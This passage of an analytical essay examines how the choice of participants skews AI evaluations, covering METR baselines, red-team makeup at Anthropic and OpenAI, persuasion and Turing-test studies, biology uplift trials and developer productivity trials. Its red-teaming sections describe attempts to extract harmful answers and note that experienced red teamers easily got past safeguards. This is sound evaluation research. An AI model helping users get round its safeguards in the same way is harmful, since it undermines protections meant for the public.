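METR has also argued that the trend matters more than the absolute times. If every baseline were five times too long, a model with a measured horizon of five hours would have an actual horizon of one hour. At METR's originally reported doubling time of about seven months, this error would delay each milestone by 16 months without changing the rate of growth.

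Witkin replies that the error may not be the same for every task. People who know the field might save little time on short tasks and a lot on long ones. Suppose the baseline for 10-minute tasks is right, but tasks measured at 10 hours really take 2 hours. Progress from the short tasks to the long ones would then be a 12-fold increase instead of a 60-fold one, and the true doubling time would be between 11 and 12 months. Nobody can rule this out without timing a different sample of people on both short and long tasks.

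Some critics think METR's method makes AI look worse than it is. METR tends to play down its human baseliners' success rates because the baseliners had weak incentives to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even these imperfect rates are a better standard for judging AI than a fixed 50% success rate, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. Whether the rates reflect ability or motivation depends on who took part and why they stopped.

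### What is missing from the records

The studies with the most detailed descriptions of their experts don't necessarily have the most complete counts of who joined and who didn't.

| Study | Invited or approached | Joined or registered | In the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paskov and colleagues | 53 | 16 | 16 |
| Gupta and colleagues | over 7,000 | over 2,000 | 527 |
| Si and colleagues | not given | 66 | 43 |
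| Jaffe and Sherburn | not given | 24 | 24 |

Even a complete count gives only an upper limit on the bias. Open advertisements have no clear response rate, because nobody knows how many suitable people saw a post on X and ignored it.

Experts' credentials don't show whether they are typical of their field, and studies sometimes report credentials for the wrong group. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. It reports that 54.5% of the experts who built the test held doctorates, and lists the experts' countries. A separate group of experts set the human baseline at about 20% accuracy, while models scored between 14% and 26%. If scientists in general would score six points higher or lower than that group, they would roughly match the best or the worst model. The question writers' qualifications don't show how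 representative the baseline group was.

Scores broken down by recruitment channel would be more informative. Suppose 12 experts recruited through staff contacts average 70 points and 12 from a job board average 55. The baseline is 62.5, but it would have been about 66 if three quarters of the experts had come through contacts. Readers could see that the choice of channel affected the baseline, and in which direction. Equal averages would be less conclusive, because some experts might hear of the study through neither channel. And if scores within each channel had a standard deviation of 15 points, a 10-point gap between two groups of 12 could easily be due to chance.

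## Who has served on AI red teams

A red team produces a list of faults rather than an average score. If its members are too alike, the list will omit the faults that none of them thought to look for, and readers won't be able to tell from the list what is missing.

### Missing faults and wrong averages

Suppose each tester independently has a chance q of finding a particular fault. With n testers,

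chance that somebody finds it = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a model gives two kinds of bad laboratory advice. One kind is general, and any virologist has a 10% chance of noticing it. The other concerns patient samples, and hospital virologists have a 20% chance of noticing it, while university researchers have no chance.

| Team | Chance of finding the general fault | Chance of finding the hospital fault |
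|---|---|---|
| 30 university researchers | 96% | 0% |
| 60 university researchers | 99.8% | 0% |
| 30 university researchers and 5 hospital virologists | 97% | 67% |

Doubling the team with people from the same group adds almost nothing, but adding five people from another group will probably uncover the hospital fault. In a human baseline, those five people would move the average by only a seventh of the gap between the two groups' averages.

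A random sample isn't ideal for this job either. If only 1% of people could recognise a particular fault, a random sample of 30 would have a 74% chance of including none of them. Organisers therefore have good reason to over-represent small groups. But if they then report the percentage of attempts that succeeded, or how harmful people found the answers on average, those figures will have the usual sampling bias.

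### Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes one of the best-documented red teams. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through MTurk and 17 through Upwork, and they made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from its models. Only 115 of the 324 completed a demographic survey. About two thirds of those respondents had a college degree, roughly twice the national share. None was under 25, and one was Hispanic.

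About 50 people made some 80% of the attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged about 28. Even if all 50 answered the survey, they would be less than half of its respondents, so it may describe the most active testers poorly. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether people's backgrounds affected what they tried or how well it worked. Pay may have made the attempts more repetitive, since MTurk workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some reused one formula with small changes.

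Ganguli and colleagues' main comparisons between models held up when they adjusted for the most prolific testers and for differences in skill. The gaps were clearer in the range of faults the testers found. The models had been trained partly on Python code, but the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. They thought that recruiting more specialists, or suggesting the idea in the instructions, might have led to such attempts. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found types of attack that worked but didn't appear in the crowdworkers' data.

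### OpenAI's experts, 2022–2024

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. It approached researchers and industry professionals in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published in 2023, acknowledged that this favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought the selection had probably influenced how testers interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also expected its recruitment to favour risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

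The Financial Times (2023) reported that Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, used English and Farsi to look for gender, racial and religious bias, particularly about head coverings. A colleague who knew no Farsi could not have run the same test, so what a red team examines can depend on a single member.

OpenAI then set up a standing network of testers, with an open call for applications until 1 December 2023. It wanted people with expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for people from under-represented groups and varied countries who spoke more than one language. Technical ability was optional, and members could contribute as little as five hours a year.

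Some of these terms still encourage self-selection. People who think the risks of AI are exaggerated probably won't describe themselves as passionate about AI safety, though they might notice faults that enthusiasts overlook. Members are paid for projects but often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which could deter people who want to publish everything they find. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers also get early access to new models, which can give them an advantage in research or business. People with such interests have an extra reason to apply.

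OpenAI used more than 100 external testers for GPT-4o, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). They worked in four phases between March and June 2024, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. This team was much broader than the one OpenAI described for GPT-4. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the range of voices and accents in the testers' recordings also helped OpenAI build tests of how the model treats different speakers.

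Totals of countries and languages don't show much about how balanced a team is. A team of 100 could include people from 29 countries with 72 Americans and one person from each of 28 other places. The testers' fields of expertise are also hard to interpret. The card lists 26 self-reported fields, which are the same ones, in the same order, as in the call for the network. Testers may have picked from OpenAI's categories, in which case the list partly reflects what the company was looking for.

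### Less about people, more about automation

More recent disclosures can be vaguer. In the summary of its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes its confidence in the model's robustness to internal and external testing and to automated red teaming, in which AI systems do the probing. The passage doesn't include the number of human testers or their backgrounds. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that the model handled difficult requests from human red teaming more safely than its predecessor did, but doesn't describe the testers there either.

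Published research has also moved towards automation. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works on red teaming, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated. Human backgrounds still influence automated red teaming, because people write the instructions. In the study's 22,500 simulated attempts by an AI tester, success rates varied with the instructions' specificity and length, and with whether they included examples or definitions of harm. The researchers conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, but they didn't test this on people.

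The people who prepare tests may be a narrow group too. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. All had backgrounds in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China. Their average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had less than a year of experience. Few used research on a product's users to decide which harms to look for.

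Both studies have selection problems of their own. Only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and Ren and colleagues found some of their interviewees by referral. Other red teams may well be more varied.

### What testers try and what users report

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, compared the subjects of conversations from three red-teaming exercises with those of conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a problem. The exercises were Anthropic's, a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and the researchers' own, which focused on hate speech, stereotypes and other social harms. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them into 20 groups by topic. These are the shares for five of the groups:

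| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Mathematics | under 1% | 9% | under 1% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

Users complained most often about the last two topics, which made up more than two fifths of the problems they flagged but hardly featured in any of the three exercises, despite the hundreds of testers involved. Who the testers were is only one possible reason. They also had different instructions, and in STAR they couldn't upload files as real users might. Users may flag an answer because it is useless, which a red team looking for dangerous answers would ignore.

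### Does a tester's background change the findings?

STAR also included an experiment on testers' backgrounds. Weidinger and colleagues recruited 313 people, of whom 225 tried to make a model break its rules and 286 judged the resulting conversations. The researchers assigned about half of the attempts involving hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group to members of that group, and the rest to other people. Group members were not significantly more or less successful than the other testers.

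The result doesn't settle whether a more varied team would find more kinds of fault. Testers had instructions specifying which rule and which group to target, so the experiment measured how well they could produce a harm somebody had already named. A person's background may matter more earlier, before anyone has thought of the harm.

Background did affect how people judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group decided that the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for others. (The paper's text gives 30% for the others, but its table gives 39%, which fits better with the separate results for hate speech and stereotypes.) For hate speech, the figures were 50% and 41%, a statistically significant gap. For stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and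 supposedly positive stereotypes.

For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people through Prolific, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. They simulated small rating teams by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of 450 images that might show bias, teams of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each typically flag 24 to 28 that the rest would pass as safe. That share, about 5–6%, would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers had favoured images that earlier raters disagreed about.

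Raters trained in a company's safety policy passed many of the biased images that the broader pool considered harmful, but agreed with the pool more often about sexually explicit and violent images. The difference makes sense, since recognising an insult can require cultural knowledge that most adults don't need to recognise blood. But Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the trained raters' demographics, so they couldn't separate the effect of background from that of training.

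In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with people who had faced a common stereotype in South Korea, that students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area are less able. They advertised on two online communities, and 117 people expressed interest. The researchers excluded seven who showed signs of trauma-related stress and selected 20 who had described being upset by the stereotype.

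These 20 people made 82 attempts, in 45-minute sessions, to get chatbots to express the prejudice. They judged that 52 attempts succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were unclear. Some participants used situations from their own lives that an outsider might not have thought of, such as the difficulty of finding work as a private tutor. No outsiders did the same task, so the 63% success rate doesn't show that experience of the prejudice made people better at finding it.

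The work was also hard on the participants. Their distress rose sharply, their regard for their own group fell, and five had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time. Kim and colleagues had good reason to exclude people at risk of trauma, but the exclusion meant that some of the people most hurt by the prejudice could not contribute what they knew.

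### The case for specialists

A narrow team can be the right one when a risk requires technical knowledge. If lay testers have no chance of recognising a fault, the formula gives zero however many and varied they are. Anthropic had this problem in 2022, when its crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs and drugs. The researchers didn't know whether the crowdworkers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve. OpenAI accordingly varies its teams, favouring natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

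That is a good argument for choosing virologists to test a model's knowledge of viruses, but it doesn't justify choosing them all from the same few universities or relying on them to find every other kind of fault. A virologist has no special ability to spot an insult in Farsi, for example, and the evidence from STAR and from image ratings suggests that people's backgrounds matter most for harms of that kind.

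Organisers can also have one group search for faults and another judge them. In STAR, people without medical training could try to get bad medical advice, and health professionals assessed the answers. A patient may ask questions that would never occur to a doctor, but is less likely to notice that the recommended dose is wrong.

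## Studies that compare different kinds of participant

To find out what other people would have done in the testers' place, researchers need to give the same task to at least two kinds of participant. Listing the testers' employers, degrees and home countries isn't enough. Few AI studies make this comparison, and those that do often also give the better-qualified group more money or more time to prepare.

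### Laypeople, tournament winners and debating champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three of their four experiments, people recruited through Prolific rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A computer randomly assigned each of them an AI persuader, a human persuader or a non-political chat with an AI. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A persuader's score was the average shift in agreement beyond any shift that followed the non-political chat.

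The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to champion debaters. The random laypeople were Prolific workers chosen to resemble the British population. To find more persuasive laypeople, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. A later experiment added canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

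| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Notice | Paid research | Live practice | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | none | none | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days | none | 3 hours | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days | none | none | 6.9 | 5.9 |

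AI's lead over the debaters was 44% smaller than its lead over the random laypeople. A study that used only crowd workers as its human baseline would therefore have greatly overestimated AI's advantage over skilled people, though it would still have correctly found that AI was more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best persuader's effect was 4 points below the AI average.

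The 44% figure depends on which AI models the humans face. The leads in the table use an average over the AI models in three experiments. Against only the models in their own experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points instead of 4.6. Against those same models, the laypeople would have trailed by about 9.6 points, and the AI lead would have shrunk by about 38%.

### Better people or better preparation?

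The groups differed in much more than how their members were chosen, so the differences in the table may not come from selection alone. The random laypeople could win a £10 bonus, while the other groups competed for a top prize of £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned about £8 extra per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, and the other groups then argued about the same ones.

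The selected laypeople beat the random ones by 2.5 points, and a rough calculation suggests that selection alone could explain at most about half of that. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that people's persuasiveness within a group has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. In a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so even a tournament that picked the best people perfectly would raise the average by about 1.2 points. The rest would be due to pay, prizes, notice, practice or chance. But the figure of 0.7 pools all the groups, and if random laypeople vary twice as much, selection could explain the whole 2.5 points.

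The coaching experiment comes closer to separating the effect of who takes part from the effect of preparation, because it gave the same people more preparation. Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what the AI would have written instead. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. So extra preparation did little for people who were already well prepared. It might have done more for the random laypeople, who had none.

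Pay doesn't seem to be decisive either. The canvassers earned almost six times as much per hour as the selected laypeople and did no better. But they had no practice on the platform, and as professional fundraisers they may be more used to talking than typing.

The speed and length of the AI's replies mattered at least as much as the choice of human participants. The AI normally replied almost at once, with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with the coached debaters. Replacing random laypeople with debaters reduced its lead by 3.6 points. Comparing two human baselines therefore requires checking the test conditions as well as the participants.

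### The people being persuaded

The audience for these arguments was also self-selected. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 audience traits changed AI's lead over human persuaders, and two did after correction for the number of tests. AI led by 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to a proposal (the 25th percentile of agreement) and by 3.7 among those fairly favourable to it (the 75th percentile). That 5-point difference is larger than the difference between AI's lead over random laypeople and its lead over elite debaters. Some of it may be a ceiling effect, since people who already agree have less room to move. AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among the better informed.

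These figures show that participants' traits can change the size of an effect. Studies of AI seldom have enough data to detect this, whereas the first two experiments alone included more than 11,500 conversations. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it doesn't depend on one unusual kind of person. But everyone in every subgroup had agreed to chat with strangers for about £12 an hour, and the researchers acknowledge that people who would never opt into such conversations may respond differently.

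### The same test in two pools

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran nearly the same test twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and then with 158 Prolific workers. They published separate results for each recruitment channel, which few AI studies do. The percentages show how often judges picked the machine as the human. "Persona" means the researchers told the model to write like an introverted young person who uses slang.

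| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Prolific workers mistook every system for the human more often than undergraduates did. For LLaMa-3.1 with a persona, the gap was 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. The Prolific workers picked it significantly more often than they picked the real human, but the undergraduates did not. Combining the two pools hides this difference, because the model was then picked 56% of the time, which suggests that judges could barely tell it from a person.

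Some verdicts also changed. Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if judges picked it at a rate not significantly below 50%. By that rule, LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-4.5 without a persona passed with Prolific workers and failed with undergraduates. GPT-4.5 with a persona passed in both pools because its result was far enough above the threshold that a shift of several points didn't change the verdict.

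The students may have done better because they had more in common with one another. Each judge had to recognise a human from their own pool, so a student could ask about the latest slang or places to eat on campus. The experiment therefore can't show whether the students were better judges or were easier to recognise as human. The models' instructions also differed slightly between the pools, since each version included facts that people in that pool would know.

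Adjusting for participants' backgrounds would probably not have closed the gap. Jones and Bergen asked people about their age, knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots, among other things, but nothing they measured predicted accuracy consistently in both pools. A researcher with only the Prolific data who reweighted it to match the students' ages and chatbot use would have had little reason to expect a different result on campus.

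### Few results by channel for experts

Breakdowns like this are especially rare for specialists. Before filtering, Shao and colleagues' data on automation included 1,060 workers from Prolific and others from Upwork and LinkedIn. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't link personal details to the answers, so they can't break down the final data by source. They found all 52 of their AI experts by word of mouth, so they have no experts recruited another way to compare them with.

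Privacy is a good reason not to publish who gave each answer, but researchers can still store a label with each answer, such as "Upwork", if the groups are large enough that nobody could identify a participant from it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared types of expert, though not recruitment channels. It checked whether the times of METR's contractors or those of maintainers better predicted what AI could do. AI's success rate was about what METR expected from the contractors' times, and worse than it expected from the maintainers' times. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At that ratio, a repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes would take a contractor between 100 minutes and 6 hours, so an AI that can do it looks much more impressive when the task is rated by the contractor's time.

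### Reasoning skill in the Boston laboratory trial

A trial can also compare kinds of participant without recruiting them separately, by measuring participants' traits and checking whether they predict the results. Hong and colleagues did this in their summer-long trial of AI help for laboratory novices. They recruited through advertisements around Boston and paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields and about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, so although these novices had little laboratory experience, many had some relevant education.

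They also averaged about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning, which is better than roughly five people in six. The test has a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Hong and colleagues gave it to 127 people at the end of the study, so the average leaves out most of those who quit.

Only nine people completed the core sequence of tasks, four with AI and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

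More people succeeded at growing cells, so Hong and colleagues used this task to study the effect of participants' traits. Among people without AI, each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.95. If someone with average reasoning for the group had a 50% chance of success, someone one standard deviation above that average would have about a 66% chance.

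This relationship gives a rough estimate of how much the sample could have raised the baseline. Among people who worked without AI and stayed to the end, 63% succeeded at growing cells. If their reasoning had been typical of the general population, and if reasoning itself causes the difference, about 45% would have succeeded. Allowing for uncertainty in the odds ratio, the range is about 27% to 60%. So the Boston success rate may be a good deal too high for people in general, even though every participant met the study's definition of a novice.

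### Why the trial can't settle who gains from AI

No test showed that a trait changed how much AI helped. The next table gives the results for the three traits that participants already had before the study, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In the last column, 1 means that AI helped people equally regardless of their level of the trait, and a figure below 1 means that AI helped less when a person had more of the trait.

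| Trait, per standard deviation | Odds of success without AI | Change in AI's effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 1.95 (1.11–3.44) | × 0.94 (0.39–2.27) |
| Biology experience | × 1.21 (0.75–1.95) | × 0.68 (0.34–1.36) |
| Experience with language models | × 1.35 (0.84–2.17) | × 0.57 (0.28–1.16) |

The figure of 0.94 for reasoning is not good evidence that reasoning makes no difference, because its range is wide. Overall, AI multiplied the odds of growing cells by about 1.8. For someone whose reasoning was one standard deviation above the group's average, the range is consistent with AI having multiplied the odds by anything from 0.7 (a small harm) to about 4.

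The estimate for experience with language models is uncertain, with a range that includes no difference and even a slight advantage for experienced users. If the estimate were accurate, AI would have tripled the odds for people one standard deviation less experienced than average and done nothing for people one standard deviation more experienced. A trial that attracted AI enthusiasts would then understate uplift, which is the opposite of what selection on gains predicts. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course on using language models before the trial, which may have narrowed any differences.

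All three estimates in the last column are below 1, so better-prepared people may have gained less. I wouldn't put much weight on that, because all three come from one task and the same small group of people. Halving the width of the ranges would take about four times as many participants, or more than 600 people in a laboratory for a summer.

We also can't learn much from the trial about kinds of people who hardly took part. If AI is most useful to people with below-average reasoning, a group with an average score of 115 contains too few of them to show it.

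### Novices in biology but not in AI

The company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio got a very different result when they studied biology work done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer hard questions and do longer coding and design tasks, with or without a choice of language models. Overall accuracy was about 5% without AI and more than 17% with it.

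The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But that interval is for an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of accuracies when accuracy improves. Going from 5% to 17% means giving about 3.4 times as many correct answers, which is still a large improvement.

The 57 participants formed two groups. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Most were in-person staff paid $28 an hour. They had studied subjects such as English, film and communications, although one was taking a computer science degree and another was studying neuroscience as part of a master's in psychology. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the coding and design tasks for $50 an hour, typically one task each.

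"Novice" here means new to biology. Some people in both groups had already evaluated language models or written prompts for them, and Zhang and colleagues say their participants included "expert red teamers". An experienced red teamer may get more out of a chatbot than an ordinary novice would, and may also get past its safeguards more easily. About 90% of the participants who had AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. That is worrying, but a group that includes experienced red teamers isn't the best one for measuring how well safeguards stop beginners.

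The number of answers also makes the written part of the study look larger than it was. The ten non-scientists worked through 206 questions, mostly with two people to a question, so each supplied about 40 answers. That many answers helps to average out lucky guesses and unusually easy questions, but not the peculiarities of just ten people. Each person alternated between working with and without AI, which kept differences in ability from distorting the comparison, but the result is still only the uplift for those ten people.

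The study also can't show whether scientists gain more from AI than non-scientists, because the two groups never did the same tasks. Its comparison of novices with experts is affected by how much time each group had. On a virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the experts might have narrowed the six-point gap with equal time.

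### Why the two biology studies disagree

The studies differed in too many other ways to safely conclude that experience explains why Scale AI's more experienced participants seemed to gain much more from AI than the Boston undergraduates, who seemed to gain little.

| | Boston laboratory trial | Scale AI and SecureBio study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 non-scientists, mostly hourly staff, and 47 people with technical backgrounds |
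| Familiarity with AI | Four-hour course for everyone | Some had evaluated AI models before |
| Work | By hand, in a laboratory | Questions and design tasks on a computer |
| Time | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Main measure | Completing a sequence of tasks | Accuracy |
| AI safeguards | Safety filters off | Safeguards in place |

The kind of work probably matters most. A language model can answer some written questions outright, but it can't carry out the physical steps of a lab experiment. In Boston, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to do those steps by hand.

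The effect of AI also varied from task to task when the kind of participant stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues' technical group averaged 0.17 on one coding task without AI and 0.78 with it. On a long design task, people from the same group scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it, possibly because everyone had received the key research paper. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI were 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells but only 0.85 times as likely to succeed at another task, and chance could explain either figure. Recruitment can't explain these differences within a study, so it's hard to attribute the difference between two studies to recruitment.

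Participants' skill with AI may still have affected the results. On several of the written tests, the models alone did much better than the people using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. People who trusted the models more, or knew better when to trust them, could have gained more. The Boston trial did not show that experience with AI increases the benefit, but it relied on self-reported experience, and few if any of its undergraduates are likely to have been professional red teamers.

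Each study tested only one kind of participant on one kind of work, so comparing them can't show which of the two explains the difference in results. To find out, researchers would have to test Scale AI's participants in the Boston laboratory or give the Boston undergraduates the written questions. If Scale AI's participants did no better than the students in the laboratory, the type of work would be the likelier explanation, and if they did much better, the choice of participants would be.

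## When participants refuse to work without AI

An uplift trial needs people to do some of the work without AI, and by late 2025 some programmers refused to. METR had measured AI's effect on experienced programmers earlier that year. When it repeated the trial with newer tools, some of the keenest AI users declined to take part, and many of those who joined did not submit the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. METR decided that the second trial's result was unreliable and started looking for other designs.

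### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports the first trial. Its 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers mostly cancelled out.

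The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The unadjusted gap is larger, at 34%, because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder.

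METR looked for participants through professional networks, Reddit groups about Python and machine learning, and the profiles of active contributors to popular GitHub projects. Fifty-one people filled in an interest form. METR chose about 20 who had a substantial record on their project and were free to take part, and several dropped out early for unrelated reasons. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do.

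The label "experienced open-source developers" covers quite different people. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who works on the code of the web forum LessWrong says the label wrongly suggests a leading contributor to a widely used library. Another participant was the only active maintainer of a million-line project that imitates a web browser, and did 19 tasks for the trial at weekends. That developer's employer prohibited most outside AI coding tools, so the developer was used to working without them during the week and gave up little by agreeing to do half of the trial's tasks that way.

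### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers supplied more than 800 tasks, and METR now paid them $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
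|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates are compatible with AI making no difference. A rough calculation from their intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two groups about a third of the time, so the table doesn't show that the returning developers gained more.

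Chance is a less convincing explanation for the change from 19% slower to 18% faster. But the first figure includes six developers who didn't come back, so part of the change could come from who returned. In a progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. Becker and colleagues more cautiously called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, which fits the numbers better.

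### Three ways of losing data

The trial lost some developers before it began because more people than before told METR they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even if they were paid and could choose the tasks. One developer from the first trial felt "torn" between helping with the research and using AI. METR (2026) doesn't report how many declined, but concluded that it was systematically missing the developers with the highest expectations of AI. The comparison is still fair for the developers who joined, but they were less enthusiastic about AI than those who declined.

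The study also lost tasks that developers never submitted. Developers had to list their tasks before learning which ones they would have to do without AI, and 30% to 50% of them told METR that they had held some back because of this. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the submitted tasks, but those tasks are no longer typical of the developer's work.

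Unfinished tasks can bias the comparison because developers abandon them after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. That person's times with AI can only be compared with other people's times without it, which reintroduces the differences in skill that the design was meant to remove.

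Suppose half of the tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 8, and AI halves both. The average is 5 hours without AI and 2.5 with it, a saving of 50%. If developers give up on half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average for the tasks they finish without it falls to 4 hours, and the apparent saving falls to 37.5%. If they give up on all the long ones, the average falls to 2 hours, and AI seems to make the work take 25% longer.

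The adjustment METR used in the first trial would correct for this if developers could predict which tasks would be long, but it can't correct for tasks they abandoned because the work proved harder than forecast.

Uneven completion was not much of a problem in the first trial. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task was too hard, and told METR that AI had nothing to do with those decisions. Among developers who didn't accidentally leave any assigned tasks unfinished, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall result.

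### How much the withheld tasks could matter

Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit, as it did for the new developers, and would save 50% on the tasks they withhold. If they withhold 30% of their tasks, the average saving across all their work is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 50 = 17.8%, more than four times what the trial measured. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Share of tasks withheld | AI saves nothing on them | AI saves 20% on them | AI saves 50% on them |
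|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 12.0% | 27.0% |

METR's survey doesn't show which row is right. Its figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, whether one or twenty. If all developers had the same number of tasks and 40% of them each withheld 30% of theirs, only 12% of all tasks would be missing, and the average saving would be 9.5%.

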